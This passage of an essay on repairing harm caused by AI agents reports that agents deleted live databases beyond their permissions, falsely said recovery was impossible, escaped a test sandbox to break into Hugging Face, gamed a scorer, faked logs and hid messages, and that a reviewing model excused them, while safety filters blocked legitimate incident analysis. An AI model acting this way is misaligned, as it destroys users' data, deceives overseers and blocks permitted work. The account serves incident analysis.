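Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted live data, and called this unacceptable. So the freeze, the deletion, the false claim about rollback and the recovery are all fairly well established, but the agent's reason for deleting the data is not. Much of the press coverage repeated the agent's own explanation, that it had panicked and made a catastrophic error of judgement. The agent was responding to Lemkin, who had asked, as Tom's Hardware reports, "So you deleted our entire database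 without permission during a code and action freeze?" That question already states most of what happened, and a language model can answer it by writing a plausible apology, so the answer is not a record of what led the model to issue the command.

Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its claim that rollback was impossible or not known what recovery options it had. Asking the agent which was true would only have produced another plausible answer. A log showing whether it had looked for an earlier version would have been better evidence. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Analytics India Magazine still reported that the deletion could not be reversed, in an article that also covered the safeguards Masad announced after Lemkin had his data back.

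Those safeguards included separate databases for development and live use, a one-click restore from backups, a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat, and a requirement that the agent consult Replit's documentation. The last addresses the false claim most directly. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund. Replit's users now have to type "restore" to bring back a backup of a live database. Replit's *Data recovery* warns them that the restore replaces the current data and that only Replit's support staff can get that data back.

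### PocketOS and the backups on the same volume

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, with a single command that took nine seconds. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the data was on servers run by Railway, a cloud company. Crane lost more than Lemkin had, and he could not recover the data himself.

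The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the agent found a credential mismatch and "fixed" it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it had found, which nobody at PocketOS realised could delete volumes. The Verge advises some caution because part of the story comes from the agent. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it wrote what he called a confession, listing the safety rules it had broken. Those may well be the right rules, but the confession, like the Replit agent's apology, does not explain why the agent broke them.

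Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the agent. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the live data and let one command delete both without confirmation. Backups stored this way protect against a bad edit but not against the loss of the volume.

Railway at first seemed unable to recover anything, so PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* reports that Railway restored the data a few days later. Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The press generally describes a 30-hour outage, but Crane called his original post a 30-hour timeline, so the figure may only cover the time until he wrote it. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production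 Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), which is not a strong source, reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of joining the discussion under Crane's post. Millions of people had seen the post by then or soon afterwards.

If that is right, most of the delay came from finding someone at Railway able and willing to do the work. Lemkin could start his rollback as soon as he doubted the agent, but Crane depended on his provider. Crane's post seems to have helped, much as a television drama helped the subpostmasters. A customer without an audience might have waited longer or accepted the first answer.

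### The aftermath of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. During the test, hundreds of its agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat.

Hugging Face noticed the activity first, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and its staff had locked the agents out by 13 July. The company announced the break-in three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

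According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert about its own research systems on 19 July led its staff to files, including Hugging Face credentials, that the agents had stored on another company's service. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials replaced, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the break-in. From this, OpenAI began to realise that its own agents were the intruders, a week after Hugging Face had stopped them. It said so publicly the following day.

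OpenAI could have found out much earlier. It had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities, which was acceptable only if the test environment kept them contained. That condition began to fail in May, when an internal team saw agents in the research environment using the internet without permission and leaving one another messages on a server meant for distributing software. On 27 June an alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the same server to exchange messages and probe the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

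On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had used. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) adds that OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had found another way to leave messages. OpenAI had repaired the server before the people in charge of the response understood what the agents had been using it for.

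The repairs went much further after 20 July. In the first hours, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages. They then began rebuilding the affected systems from scratch. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the machines they had taken over and replaced the exposed credentials. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on.

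Stopping the agents would not have been enough. Most of those attacking Hugging Face stopped running on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine. But on 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. The same problem arises when the car-painting AI is switched off but its machines are still running, except that here the key material and code had no effect until another agent used them.

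Neither company could undo the disclosure of private data. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, and one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists access to five customer datasets and some metadata. Replacing a stolen password makes it useless, but there is no similar remedy for a dataset that somebody has read. OpenAI can restrict access to the copies it holds, but the agents also passed results through public text-sharing sites, so other copies may exist. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which created work for people whose data the agents may never have touched.

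OpenAI blocked the test from running, at least initially cut its research agents off from outside networks, and removed the software server from their environment. It also deactivated and encrypted the model that had done most of the damage. Its longer-term plans include overlapping security controls, monitoring of the models' written reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents. This is all OpenAI's own account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' work, but the agreed scope of their investigation excluded OpenAI's repairs.

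### How far to trust the record

OpenAI's first account needed correcting too. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", but a week later it clarified that it had never intended to release that model. It had also written that the agents were looking for the solutions to the test, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Honest early reports often contain mistakes like these. Publishing within a day was still better than waiting for a complete explanation, because other companies needed to know about the problem before they needed to know the motive.

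Logs are usually better evidence than an agent's explanation, but the agents had tampered with the logs too. They expected the scorer to read them, so some agents found a way to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such fakes. The fakes that investigators found were all small tests, but they could not rule out better-hidden fakes.

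This matters for the recovery systems described earlier, which use a log of the agent's actions to choose what to reverse. If the agent can alter the log, the system may cancel a booking the agent never made and leave a real one in place. The log, like the backups, therefore has to be stored where the agent cannot write to it.

### Where each repair broke down

The three cases failed at different stages.

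| Stage | Replit | PocketOS | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Lemkin noticed within about a day | The outage made it obvious | Hugging Face noticed; OpenAI missed signs for weeks |
| Honest report | The agent admitted the deletion but wrongly ruled out recovery | The agent admitted breaking rules, and Crane published an account | Hugging Face reported in three days, OpenAI a day after finding its role |
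| Authority to repair | Lemkin had it | Only Railway had it | Each company had it for its own systems |
| Technical means | A built-in rollback | Data that Railway could still recover | Rebuilt machines and new credentials |
| Residue | Lost time and trust | An outage and days of manual work | Private data that the agents had read or copied |

In both deletions, the recovery tools worked once the right person used them. Lemkin might not have recovered his data if he had believed the agent, and Crane nearly lost his because he could not reach it himself. At Hugging Face, the worst failure was in detection. The agents could read more with every hour of access, and no later repair could undo that. A deletion can sometimes be repaired a few days later, as Crane's was.

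Hugging Face also found that authority over its own systems did not give its staff the tools they needed. They wanted to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on their own machines and finished in hours work that would normally take days. For a while, then, they had less help from the leading models in repairing the damage than the agents had had in causing it. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to models with fewer of these restrictions.

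### Why the agent is a poor judge

One reason not to rely on an agent's opinion about whether the harm it caused can be undone is that the harm may have come from a false belief about the system, and the agent may reason about recovery from the same belief. For example, one of the agents attacking Hugging Face did not realise that the company had shut it out. It took the error messages to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for the service to recover.

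An agent may also know only about the copies it can reach. The safest backup is one the agent can't delete, and often it can't see that backup either. A database with well-protected copies then looks the same to the agent as a database with none. So when the owner has prepared well, the agent will tend to underestimate how much data can be recovered.

Asking a second agent to review the first helps less than one might hope. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it often sided uncritically with the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another copy of the model checked the analysis and suggested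 that it might have overstated how serious the incident was, because the other agents had approved the change.

An agent's false report that deleted data can't be recovered may also become true if the customer believes it and waits. Replit currently keeps seven days of history for live databases on one of its paid plans, so a customer on that plan who waits longer can no longer use the history to undo the deletion. A customer who starts again from scratch, as PocketOS did, will soon have new records that a late restore could overwrite.

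The claim is usually worth testing. Suppose a lost database is worth £10,000 to its owner, and after hearing the agent's answer she thinks a rollback has only a 5 per cent chance of working. Trying is still worth £500 on average, and it may take only a few minutes. She should first save a copy of the current state, in case the rollback removes something she needs. She should also ask someone who can see the provider's storage, and ask again if the first answer is no, since Railway's first answer was discouraging too.

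### Who should carry out the reversal

After a serious accident, the agent should stop and ask, hand over its log, and lose its ability to change anything. A person who can see the backups should then check what is recoverable, and the owner should decide whether to restore it. An agent that still has the access it used to delete a database could destroy the remaining copy while trying to restore it. This process is slower than letting the agent fix its own mistake, and it would be excessive for a misplaced file. The person in charge can still use AI for the work, as Hugging Face did, provided it is a different system that someone else controls.

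The same reasoning partly applies to companies. It would have been strange for OpenAI to repair Hugging Face's servers, because Hugging Face knew them better and had no reason to let OpenAI's software back in. But Hugging Face could not have found everyone affected, because only OpenAI had the transcripts. In them, OpenAI found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and it promised to notify those services. Like the hiker who owed the cabin's owner a note, a company whose agent has caused harm may owe information that nobody else can supply, even when it should leave the repairs to others.

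The hiker would presumably also apologise in the note. OpenAI's statement of 21 July thanked Hugging Face for its collaboration but did not apologise. Hugging Face apologised to its users for the disruption, although it was the victim of the break-in.
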